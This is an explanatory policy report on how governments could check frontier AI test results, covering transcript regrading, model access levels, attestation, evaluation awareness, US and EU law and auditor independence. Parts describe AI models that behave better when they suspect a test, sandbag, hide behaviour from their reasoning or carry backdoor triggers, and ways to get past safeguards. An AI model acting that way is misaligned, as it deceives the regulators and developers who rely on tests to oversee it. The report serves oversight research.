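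The documents mentioned about 600 trials, but the FDA had blacked out so much that Seife could not identify most of them, so the 57 he did identify don't show how common misconduct is. Problems at a single site often leave a large trial's conclusion intact, but readers of the articles had no chance to judge that for themselves. When an AI authority finds a faulty test, it should tell others who use the result, even if it has to keep the test questions secret.

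### How the NRC checks a reactor analysis

Nuclear reviewers spend more of their time checking calculations. At the end of 2016 the American company NuScale Power asked the NRC to certify its design for a small reactor. The application ran to nearly 12,000 pages.

Part of NuScale's safety analysis report dealt with a loss-of-coolant accident, in which water escapes from the vessel that holds the fuel. In NuScale's design, valves then open, steam condenses on the cold wall of a surrounding steel container, and the water flows back to the fuel without pumps. To show that water would cover the fuel throughout the accident, the company used NRELAP5, a computer program that divides the reactor into many small volumes and calculates the pressure, temperature and flow in each from one moment to the next.

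The NRC's staff work from a standard review plan, a public manual that sets out what to examine in each chapter of the report and what counts as acceptable. They had to adapt it for NuScale because it was written for large reactors with pumps. They then sent the company requests for additional information. Staff are supposed to tie each request to a regulatory requirement, so that the company knows why the answer matters and reviewers don't ask out of curiosity.

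Some of the supporting detail was too bulky to submit, so the staff examined it in audits, reading the company's calculations at its offices or online. NuScale says it made more than two million pages available this way. Staff can't base a safety finding on a document they have seen only in an audit. If they need to rely on it, the company has to submit it formally, so that it becomes part of the record for the decision.

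The step that takes the most work is confirmatory analysis, in which the staff simulate the accident themselves. They reserve it for cases where the method is new, the margin is small or the consequences of an error would be severe. For the NuScale reactor, they built their own model in TRACE, the NRC's accident program, and compared the results with the company's. The results need not match exactly, but if one program predicts that the fuel stays under water and the other does not, someone has to explain the difference before the staff can accept either result. The staff completed their technical review in August 2020, and the Commission certified the design in 2023.

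### When both calculations share a source

Agreement between two programs is less reassuring if both inherited the same mistake. NuScale developed NRELAP5 from a program by the Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre. The NRC had paid for earlier versions of that program, called RELAP5, and later combined them with other programs to make TRACE. The company's program and the regulator's therefore both derive from RELAP5.

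The regulator and the developer may also rely on the same test data. NuScale checked its computer program partly against experiments at Oregon State University, on an electrically heated model one-third the height of the reactor. Nobody had built a full-size reactor of this type, so the NRC had few other measurements to check its own calculations against.

Reactor fuel is an example of how two calculations can share a mistake. Uranium fuel conducts heat less well as it ages in the reactor, so it runs hotter than a calculation for fresh fuel would suggest. In 2009, after experiments at a test reactor in Norway had revealed the size of the effect, the NRC warned that methods it had approved before 1999 might not account for it properly. A second calculation that treated ageing the same way would have produced the same wrong temperature, so reviewers also needed new measurements.

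A regulator can also approve a sound computer program and then fail to notice that a company is misusing it. In December 1995 an anonymous letter alleged that the operator of the Maine Yankee nuclear plant had justified a power increase with an inadequate accident analysis, done with its consultants' version of RELAP5. The NRC examined the calculations, found that they did not meet its requirements, and in January 1996 limited the plant to about 90% of its licensed power. It had allowed the higher power since 1989.

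### The records behind an AI test

In AI testing, a patient's record corresponds to the full transcript of a test run, including the prompt, the model's written reasoning, each tool it used and its final answer. A table of scores is like the company's summary. A reviewer who has only the scores can check the arithmetic but not whether the grades were right.

| What the developer submits | What the reviewer can do with it |
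|---|---|
| Transcripts of every run | See whether a recorded failure was a refusal, a software crash or a near miss |
| Grading scripts and instructions for human graders | Reproduce the scores, then change a doubtful rule |
| Run logs with times, settings and outcomes | Recount the attempts and look for runs that someone stopped or repeated |
| Identifiers for the model version, tools and filters | Check that the developer tested the system it wants to release |

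The model identifier should be a hash, a short string calculated from the file containing the model's weights. If anyone alters even one weight, the hash changes. The developer can then show that the tested and released weights are the same, but it has to record the tools, filters and settings separately.

Re-analysis could change the conclusion even when every original grade followed the rules. For example, a hacking test might have ten steps and a script that gives credit only for completing all ten. A model that reaches the ninth step in half its attempts would score zero, the same as one that never gets past the first. A reviewer with the transcripts can check how far each attempt got and ask what a slightly better prompt would have achieved.

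Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that to check a claimed reduction in toxic outputs, a reviewer needs the training settings, the model from before the safety training, and the reward model, which scored the outputs during training. They also report that no major developer adequately discloses how much its test questions overlap with its training text. An authority could require the developer to search the training text for each test question and submit the matches.

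Tests that use the live internet are hard to repeat because web pages change. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents for one evaluation so that others could reproduce it. If a developer can't use a fixed collection, it should at least save the pages the model saw.

### Regrading a sample

Nobody can read every transcript in a large submission, but a reviewer can regrade a random sample. A hacking test with eight set-ups and 8,000 runs in each produces 64,000 transcripts. If 1% of them have the wrong grade, a randomly chosen transcript has a 99% chance of being graded correctly. The chance that 299 randomly chosen transcripts are all graded correctly is 0.99^299, or just under 5%, so a reviewer who regrades 299 has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The total number of transcripts barely matters when it is this large,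 and a sample of 299 would work almost as well for a million transcripts with the same error rate.

| Share of transcripts with the wrong grade | Random draws for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Checking 299 randomly drawn transcripts at five minutes each would take one person about 25 hours. If the reviewer finds no wrong grades, the true error rate is probably below 1%. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong grade. A reviewer who misses half of them would need to check 598 transcripts for the same chance of finding one.

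Random sampling works well for checking an average score, but badly for checking a claim that the model never succeeds. Suppose a developer reports no successes in 8,000 attempts, but its grader marked five real successes as failures. A random sample of 299 attempts would include at least one of the five only about 17% of the time. The reviewer would do better to have another AI model read all 8,000 transcripts and pass every possible success to a person. People should also read a random sample of the rest to look for successes the screening model missed. If the same developer made both the screening model and the original grader, both may overlook the same successes.

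The people regrading should not see the original grades, which might influence them. The reviewer should draw the sample only after the developer has submitted the whole file, because a developer that knew in advance which 299 transcripts the authority would read could correct only those.

### Finding runs that are missing from the file

A reviewer who regraded every submitted transcript would learn nothing about runs the developer left out. If the developer tried 16 set-ups and submitted only the best eight, all 64,000 transcripts from those eight could still be accurate.

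But the missing runs would have used computing time. The software that assigns jobs to a company's chips can record who started each job, when it began, how long it ran and how many chips it used. Suppose each of the 64,000 runs used an average of three chip-minutes, for a total of 3,200 chip-hours. If the logs show 5,000 chip-hours of work on that test, the remaining 1,800 would be enough for another 36,000 runs. Part of the gap may come from debugging or crashed jobs, so the gap is only a reason to ask questions. The developer should be able to match each job to a submitted run or explain why there isn't one.

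By comparing total chip-hours, a reviewer can detect only large omissions. A quick trial of 300 attempts would use about 15 chip-hours, too little to notice in a total of 3,200. To find it, the reviewer would need to match individual jobs to reported tests, or compare the number of requests each model version received with the number of transcripts. A developer could still hide a test by running it under another project's name or on a contractor's machines.

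The developer could also alter the logs, since it keeps them. Cloud providers' bills and contractors' invoices are harder to falsify because another company produced them for a different purpose. A developer that owns its data centres may have no such records. The regulator could require the developer to send a hash of that day's logs at the end of each day, which would expose any later edits. Inspectors could then visit, pick a week at random, and ask the staff to account for every job that used the model.

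## Getting access to the model and testing it directly

The developer's logs and transcripts cover only the tests it chose to run. If it never tested whether its model could break into a waterworks' control system, the regulator can't find the answer in those records and has to run that test itself. A law or an agreement then has to specify which versions of the model the testers get, how much of their internals they can inspect and how long the testers have. It also has to specify who supplies the computing power, where the testing takes place and what the testers may publish.

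### How far testers can see into the model

Outside testers have mostly had black-box access, which lets them send prompts and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that such access can't support a thorough review. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so a tester who finds nothing dangerous may have missed the prompts that produce dangerous answers.

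A backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training, is the extreme case. If a model writes sabotaged code whenever a prompt contains a secret string of eight lower-case letters and digits, there are about 2.8 trillion possible strings. Trying them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take 89 years. A tester who can examine the model's internal workings has other ways to look for the trigger.

By January 2026 the discussion had moved on to how much more access testers need. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) follows Casper and colleagues in separating black-box access from grey-box access, which gives testers a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access, which gives them a full view. The paper reviews earlier research and public company documents, and Casper is one of its authors, so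 it isn't independent support for the 2024 argument.

| Access | What testers can do | What it can reveal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version only | Use the product as a customer would | Weak safeguards | Harm happens before anyone finds the problem |
| Black-box, before release | Send prompts, sometimes with filters off, refusals removed or reasoning visible | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | A tester misuses the unprotected version |
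| Grey-box | See the probability of each possible next word; retrain the model on their own data | Abilities that prompting misses | Leaks of design details or of ways around the safeguards |
| White-box | Read and change the model's internal signals | Hidden behaviour and concealed abilities | Reconstruction or theft of the weights |

At the black-box level, the most useful thing to ask for is probably a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests. The authority should test it alongside the version meant for release to see how hard the safeguards are to get past. But a dishonest tester could use the helpful-only version to help with a real cyberattack.

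Visible reasoning helps testers interpret a failure. When a model doesn't complete a hacking task, its reasoning may show that it never found the weakness, or that it found the weakness but stopped because the request looked harmful. Only the first would be evidence that the model lacks the ability. As Google's accidental penalty showed, though, a behavior can disappear from a model's reasoning while the model keeps doing it. Developers also have a commercial reason to hide the raw reasoning, because competitors could use it to train their own models.

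Grey-box access can save testers a lot of sampling. If a model gives the correct next step in a dangerous procedure once in 10,000 tries, a tester who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When the step is a single word, a tester who sees the probabilities can read that word's probability after one try. This doesn't work for longer tasks, because a model can complete them in a huge number of different wordings.

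Testers with grey-box access can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. This can bring out abilities that no prompt reveals. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable for models that customers will be able to modify, since those customers could bring out the same abilities. But the model's output probabilities can reveal trade secrets. Researchers have used them to work out details of a closed model's size and architecture.

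With white-box access, testers can calculate, rather than guess, which small change to the model's internal signals would make it stop refusing. They can also train a simple detector to recognise the signals that accompany lying. According to Charnock and colleagues, such methods have been the most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in models whose weights are public. No outside tester had yet tried them on a closed model. They should work there too, but an authority would be among the first to test this.

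The greatest risk is theft of the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief with enough chips could run it without filters or monitoring, and the developer could never recall it.

Testers can do white-box work without having a copy of the model's weights. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers run permitted operations through an interface, or bring testers to a secure room at its offices. Charnock and colleagues add precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and a log of every action. They think these precautions make grey-box access practical now. They would reserve white-box access mainly for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, when the decision to release depends on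 the test results. An approving authority would base its release decisions on test results, so it should have a right to white-box access to any model that is that much more capable.

Testers also need information about the model. Without the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), they can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from those instructions. The developer's earlier test results show them where to test more closely. Developers can easily provide most of this information, but testers need time to use it.

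### Time and computing power

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Developers have often allowed much less. Britain's AI Security Institute and the private evaluator Apollo Research had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. They judge that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because there isn't time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that failed.

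Longer testing takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. It also gives the developer more time to change the model before release. The authority could require the developer to freeze the model when testing starts, or at least to report every change and allow time to repeat the affected tests.

Extra days help little without enough computing power. In the earlier example of a strict pass mark, testers needed 1,055 attempts to reduce the chance of a lucky pass to 0.0025%. If each attempt uses eight chips for eight hours, the test takes 67,520 chip-hours. Testers would need almost a year with only eight chips, but could finish in 21 days with about 134 chips running continuously.

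A developer that supplies the computing power can therefore weaken a test without refusing anything by limiting how many requests the testers may send. If a legal right to "access" doesn't mention capacity, the developer could satisfy it by providing one slow account. Before testing starts, the authority should work out how many attempts it needs, and the developer should have to provide enough capacity for them. Deeper access can partly make up for a shortage of capacity, since testers who can see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs need fewer attempts.

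### Where the tests run and what testers may publish

Testing on the developer's servers keeps the weights in one place, but the developer may see the authority's prompts. It could then train its next model on them, deliberately or because someone added the logs to the training data. The authority would need a guarantee that the developer won't store the prompts, and a way to check.

If the authority runs the model on its own machines, its test questions stay secret, but it has to protect the weights, and governments have lost dangerous software before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to America's National Security Agency, and criminals used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. An authority that wants to hold frontier weights should first have to pass the same security audit as the developer. For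 most tests, the better compromise seems to be a locked-down site at the developer's premises, where the authority controls the questions.

Testers also need to know what they may publish. A report that describes how to get past a model's filters is useful to attackers until the developer has fixed the weakness. But a developer could call a poor test score confidential business information, and a broad secrecy agreement might stop the authority from warning other regulators or giving reasons for its decision. A fair rule would give the developer a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to point out trade secrets and factual errors. The developer could ask for more time to repair a weakness but could not veto a finding.

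### Executive Order 14409

The current American review is voluntary and concentrates on hacking. Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies develop classified benchmarks for a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order creates no comparable benchmarks for biological weapons or for a model's tendency to deceive.

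Classified questions are useful because developers can't train for them. But outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good, and a developer may find it hard to dispute a result. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. The public release comes later, so a developer could change the model in response to its partners' experience after the government's testers have finished.

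The order doesn't specify the depth of access, the computing power or the model versions that developers should provide. It left the design of the framework to agencies working with the developers, which gave the companies a chance to influence the terms. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and sent edits. In August, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its standards for judging models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) said that basic questions about how the order would work remained open.

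### Senator Warner's bills

Warner had already proposed making access compulsory. His U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061), would require a developer to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before putting it on the market. This would include access to the weights, the configuration files and the software needed to run the model.

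With the weights, the agency could do white-box tests, remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, and run as many attempts as its own computers allowed. The clause would not entitle it to the training data, the developer's test results or checkpoints from earlier in training. The 21 days are about 15 working days, which is less than the European code recommends. Charnock and colleagues expect testers with that much time to find mostly obvious problems.

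The bill would also create a shared test site, where operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could see, before a new model's release, how it affects their systems. Researchers using the site could publish their findings, except where the NSA needed to protect classified or proprietary information. For computing resources, the bill refers to a programme set up under President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

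Developers would not need approval to release a model. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls the proposal a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The NSA would offer guidance that the developer could ignore. The firm also notes that the bill doesn't explain what happens if the agency hasn't finished testing after 21 days, or how disputes about the results would be settled. As written, the bill would let the developer release the model on day 22 whatever the testers had found.

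The bill's penalty for failing to provide access starts at $100,000 a day and has no maximum. At the starting rate, the fines would take about 55 years to add up to the $2 billion release used earlier as an illustration. The procedure before a prosecution might matter more, because the Attorney General would first have to give the developer seven days to comply, which would require withdrawing the model from the market as well as handing over access.

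The bill covers any model that performs well at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to perform well at them. A new board would develop tests for whether a model qualifies, but the developer would probably have to judge its own model first. King & Spalding advise companies to be ready to document how they reached that judgement.

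The Senate referred S. 5061 to its Commerce Committee on 21 July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*, a page on a bill-tracking site. On 29 September Warner made another attempt, seeking unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Any one senator can refuse unanimous consent, and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, did so, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported the same day that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

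### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

The European route is the only one of the three that is already binding. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is obeying the Act, if the documents it has requested are not enough. The Office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate wider risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

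The Commission can demand access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, so a provider might argue that they are excluded, but the wording seems broad enough to include white-box testing. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. A provider that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that gives misleading answers.

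Article 92 works more like a power to investigate than a routine test before release. The Commission needs grounds to use it, and by the time it has gathered documents and written a reasoned request, the public may have been using the model for months. Unlike the NSA under S.5061, the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model from the market if it finds a serious risk.

| | Executive Order 14409 | S.5061 | Article 92 |
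|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force, voluntary | Proposed | Law |
| When access happens | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | From at least 21 calendar days before release | When the Commission has grounds to ask |
| What testers get | Access of unspecified depth | Weights and the software to run them | An interface or other technical means, including source code |
| Penalty for refusing | None | At least $100,000 a day | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
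| Is approval needed for release? | No | No | No |

### The American and British testing institutes

Most government experience of testing frontier models comes from two institutes that test by agreement with developers. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

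Developers have sometimes given the institutes considerably more than black-box access. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic provided several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters work, the scores they assign and their known weaknesses. The results suggest that such access is useful. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer. An attacker who combined the flaws with another trick could have taken control of the agent's computer about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

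That cooperation succeeded, but OpenAI chose to grant the access and to publish what happened. The institutes can't insist on an earlier start, a version of the model they weren't given, or another week of testing. A company that expects a bad result can offer less access, and the public may never find out.

Voluntary access also leaves one government's testers vulnerable to pressure from another. News reports in September 2026 said the US government had asked to test new models ahead of Britain. If the release date doesn't move, the institute that goes second has fewer days for testing. It may also receive a later version of the model, which would make it harder for the institutes to confirm each other's results. They could avoid both problems by testing the same frozen version at the same time and splitting the work.

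### Checking that the tested model is the released one

A government that tests a model before release needs some assurance that customers will get the same model. If it holds the weights, it can compare their hash with the hash of the file the developer plans to release. For a model with public weights, anyone can then make the same comparison.

The hash is less useful when the model runs on the developer's servers, because testers see only the answers sent over the internet. The developer can hand over the correct hash while its servers run something else.

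Secure hardware can help the authority confirm that a server is running the model it tested. Some chips contain a secret key that the manufacturer installed. When the server loads a model, the chip calculates the hash of the software and weights and signs the result with its key. The authority can then check the signature with the manufacturer and compare the hash with the one it recorded during testing, without the weights leaving the server.

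This technique, called remote attestation, has weaknesses. In October 2025 researchers described an attack, TEE.fail, that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which the developer or its cloud provider always has. Charnock and colleagues also say that secure computing tools must become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate before testers can rely on them at scale.

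The authority can also repeat some of its tests after release, using ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't link to the government. In a similar test, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering versions of Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. The answers from 11 of the 31 differed by more than chance would explain. Some of the companies may have compressed the model to save money, which can change its behaviour without any intention to deceive.

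Repeat tests need enough prompts to detect a small change. If the tested version refused 95% of harmful requests and the released one refuses 90%, testers need about 430 prompts on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They also need a baseline from the exact configuration that the developer intends to release, including its filters and system prompt, because a helpful-only version will behave differently from the public product.

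The regulator should test the model through anonymous accounts, because a developer could write software that detects the regulator's accounts and makes the model behave more safely on them. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. Regulators had direct access to the cars and still approved them, because the software detected laboratory tests and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring the exhaust while driving.

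### When the model recognises the test

An AI model can behave differently under test even if nobody has programmed it to. Training data contains a lot of text about AI testing, and many tests look artificial, so a model might recognize that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. One clue might be a company email archive that contains only six messages, one of which reveals an easy way to commit fraud.

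In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The tests therefore contained very little evidence about how the model acts when it believes the situation is real, though this doesn't prove that the suspicion made it behave better.

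An invented example shows how large the error could be. A model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it treats as real and in none of those it treats as possible tests. It treats 96% of the authority's trials as possible tests, but only 5% of its real work.

| | Authority's tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tasks where the model suspects nothing | 40 | 950 |
| Expected misbehaviour | 2 | about 48 |

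The tests would suggest that the model misbehaves 0.2% of the time, when the true rate in use is nearly 5%. The testers could look only at the 40 cases without suspicion, but there is a 13% chance that those would contain no misbehaviour. Those cases may also be unusual, perhaps the ones with the least temptation. And a model that doesn't mention a suspicion in its reasoning may still have one.

Running more attempts doesn't help, but making the tests more realistic helps somewhat. If the developer shares suitable records, testers can build tests from real customers' tasks and check whether the model still suspects it is being tested. But as models improve, they will probably get better at noticing small differences between the tests and real use.

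A more promising method requires white-box access, so a tester who can only send prompts can't use it. Researchers look for the internal signals that appear when a model identifies a situation as a likely test, weaken them, and run the test again. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and in some cases the model misbehaved more often. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research had already warned that the model's low rates of deception might be partly due to its awareness of being tested. The method isn't conclusive, because weakening one signal can disturb others and make a model behave badly for unrelated reasons.

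Even an authority that has the model's weights depends on the developer to explain its findings. If a model suspects a test 96% of the time, its training may have included many exercises resembling the authority's tests. It may have been rewarded for behaving well in them, or it may just be good at spotting artificial situations. The training records would help to distinguish these explanations. Checkpoints saved during training would also help, by showing when the suspicion appeared, as would variants that the developer trained without those exercises. The authority would also want to know how often the model suspects a test during real work, and only the developer has those records.

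S.5061 would not require developers to hand over any of this, and the executive order doesn't mention it. The European Commission can ask for documents under a separate article of the AI Act, but it has to know what to ask for. And no one can supply a checkpoint that the developer has deleted. The law should therefore make developers keep checkpoints at regular intervals during training and send the authority a hash of each one on the day they save it. Testers could then check that the copy they receive months later matches the original.

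## Choosing, paying and overseeing independent testers

Few governments have enough specialists to run every test, so private testers will probably do much of the testing. Lawmakers and companies usually promise that these testers will be independent, but that can mean little more than working for a different organisation. How freely testers can report bad news depends on who selects, pays and can dismiss them, and who sees their report first.

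A developer that selects its own tester can choose one known for lenient methods. If the developer also pays, the tester has a reason to please it in order to keep the contract next year. A developer that sees the report first can press for softer wording, or change the model and order a second test without telling the authority about the first. A developer that can dismiss the tester, as Boeing could dismiss the employees who checked its planes on the FAA's behalf, can end the work when the results start to look bad.

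Today, AI developers mostly choose, pay and oversee their independent testers themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside assessors usually get non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

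### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether these powers matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

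The system had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The Board certified the audit teams, reassessed them every two years and limited each to 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Even so, auditors and plants told researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower prices, some auditors were probably making up readings.

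Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the Board. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
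- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a negotiated fee from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which could not audit these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

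The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants that had stayed in the old system, to measure how honest its audits were. They found that 29% of those audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. For particulates (fine dust and soot), auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The auditors reported that nearly three-quarters of plants were just below the limit, where a reading would attract little attention, but only 19% were.

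Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules and not from better auditors. Any field that can't quickly replace its testers may therefore still be able to get more truthful reports from them by changing the rules.

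About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

The Board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant just over the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so it had little reason to clean up. Even honest AI testers could change nothing if the authority doesn't act on what they find.

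The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the pollution effect, which shrinks to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest 1% of readings. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the auditors might have started colluding with the people who checked them.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say for certain which mattered most. Reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests the bonuses helped. The researchers also argue that the changes depended on each other. An auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe if no one repeated the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work if auditors weren't assigned at random.

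The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. Gujarat officially adopted the reform in January 2015.

### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence did not keep auditors honest while the plants they audited chose and paid them. An AI law that relies on those safeguards alone is likely to have similar problems.

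As a rough calculation, suppose a testing firm earns a profit of $200,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years, so the client is worth $1 million. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points, writing it costs the firm an expected $500,000. If the authority re-checks 20% of reports and a re-check exposes a softened report 80% of the time, the firm has a 16% chance of being caught softening one. Losing its licence would then have to cost the firm more than about $3.1 million to deter it.

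A firm with four such clients would have that much to lose, but a firm with only one would not, so small testers that depend on a single developer are the most exposed to pressure. If the authority assigned the testers and the developer couldn't drop them, a firm could report honestly without losing the client, and even occasional re-checks might be enough to keep it honest.

Random assignment is harder when few testers are qualified. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the experiment's first year, while far fewer organisations can competently test whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon. Some of these organisations will have advised the developer or hired its former staff. AI testers also need time to learn a developer's tools and records. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex work.

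An AI authority could exclude testers with a conflict of interest, choose one of the rest at random, and assign it to the developer for two or three years. Even a random choice among three testers would stop a developer from rewarding the most lenient one. If a speciality has only one qualified tester, the authority might have to skip the draw, but it could still control that tester's pay and dismissal.

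Repeat tests should work better for AI than for pollution. A factory's waste water can change between two visits, but a frozen model stays the same. A second team can therefore repeat a test on it with the same settings, and any large difference between the two results would need an explanation.

Paying testers for accuracy needs more care. In Gujarat both readings measured the same thing, so an auditor whose reading matched the second one had probably done the job well. But an AI tester's most valuable discovery may be a danger that the second team missed. If the authority paid testers for agreeing with each other, they would stick to standard tests. The authority should limit the bonus to routine tests and judge an unexpected discovery by whether someone else can reproduce it from the transcript.

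A small market might also help, because everyone would soon hear about a tester who missed something serious. Duflo and colleagues doubt that this is enough, noting that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without a regulator's oversight.

### The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal for independent AI testing is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Congress has not passed it, and the text dated 22 July 2026 had no bill number or named committee. The bill would combine a yearly audit for large developers with a deeper assessment for the very largest.

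Section 4(c) covers developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Each would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other. The developer could pay for the audit but could not make the fee depend on the result.

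That bar on financial interests is weaker than it seems because the bill doesn't define the term. It clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it may not cover one that hopes to sell the developer other services, a familiar danger in accounting. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. An AI law should explicitly bar testers from selling the developer anything else, and specify how long before and after the audit the ban applies.

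The auditor would give its report to the developer, which would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report would have to describe the auditor's methods, any significant departures from the framework and any conflicts of interest. But the developer would see the report before the government did, and nothing in the section would stop the developer from replacing an auditor it disliked.

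American securities law offers an inexpensive partial remedy. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the former auditor. It must also ask that auditor to say publicly whether the company's account is right. A similar rule for AI would leave developers free to change testers but make it harder to do so quietly.

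### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

Section 5 of the bill would require developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. An earlier discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also had a part on independent verification.

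An IVO would check whether a developer had kept its promises and judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessment would include models used only inside the company.

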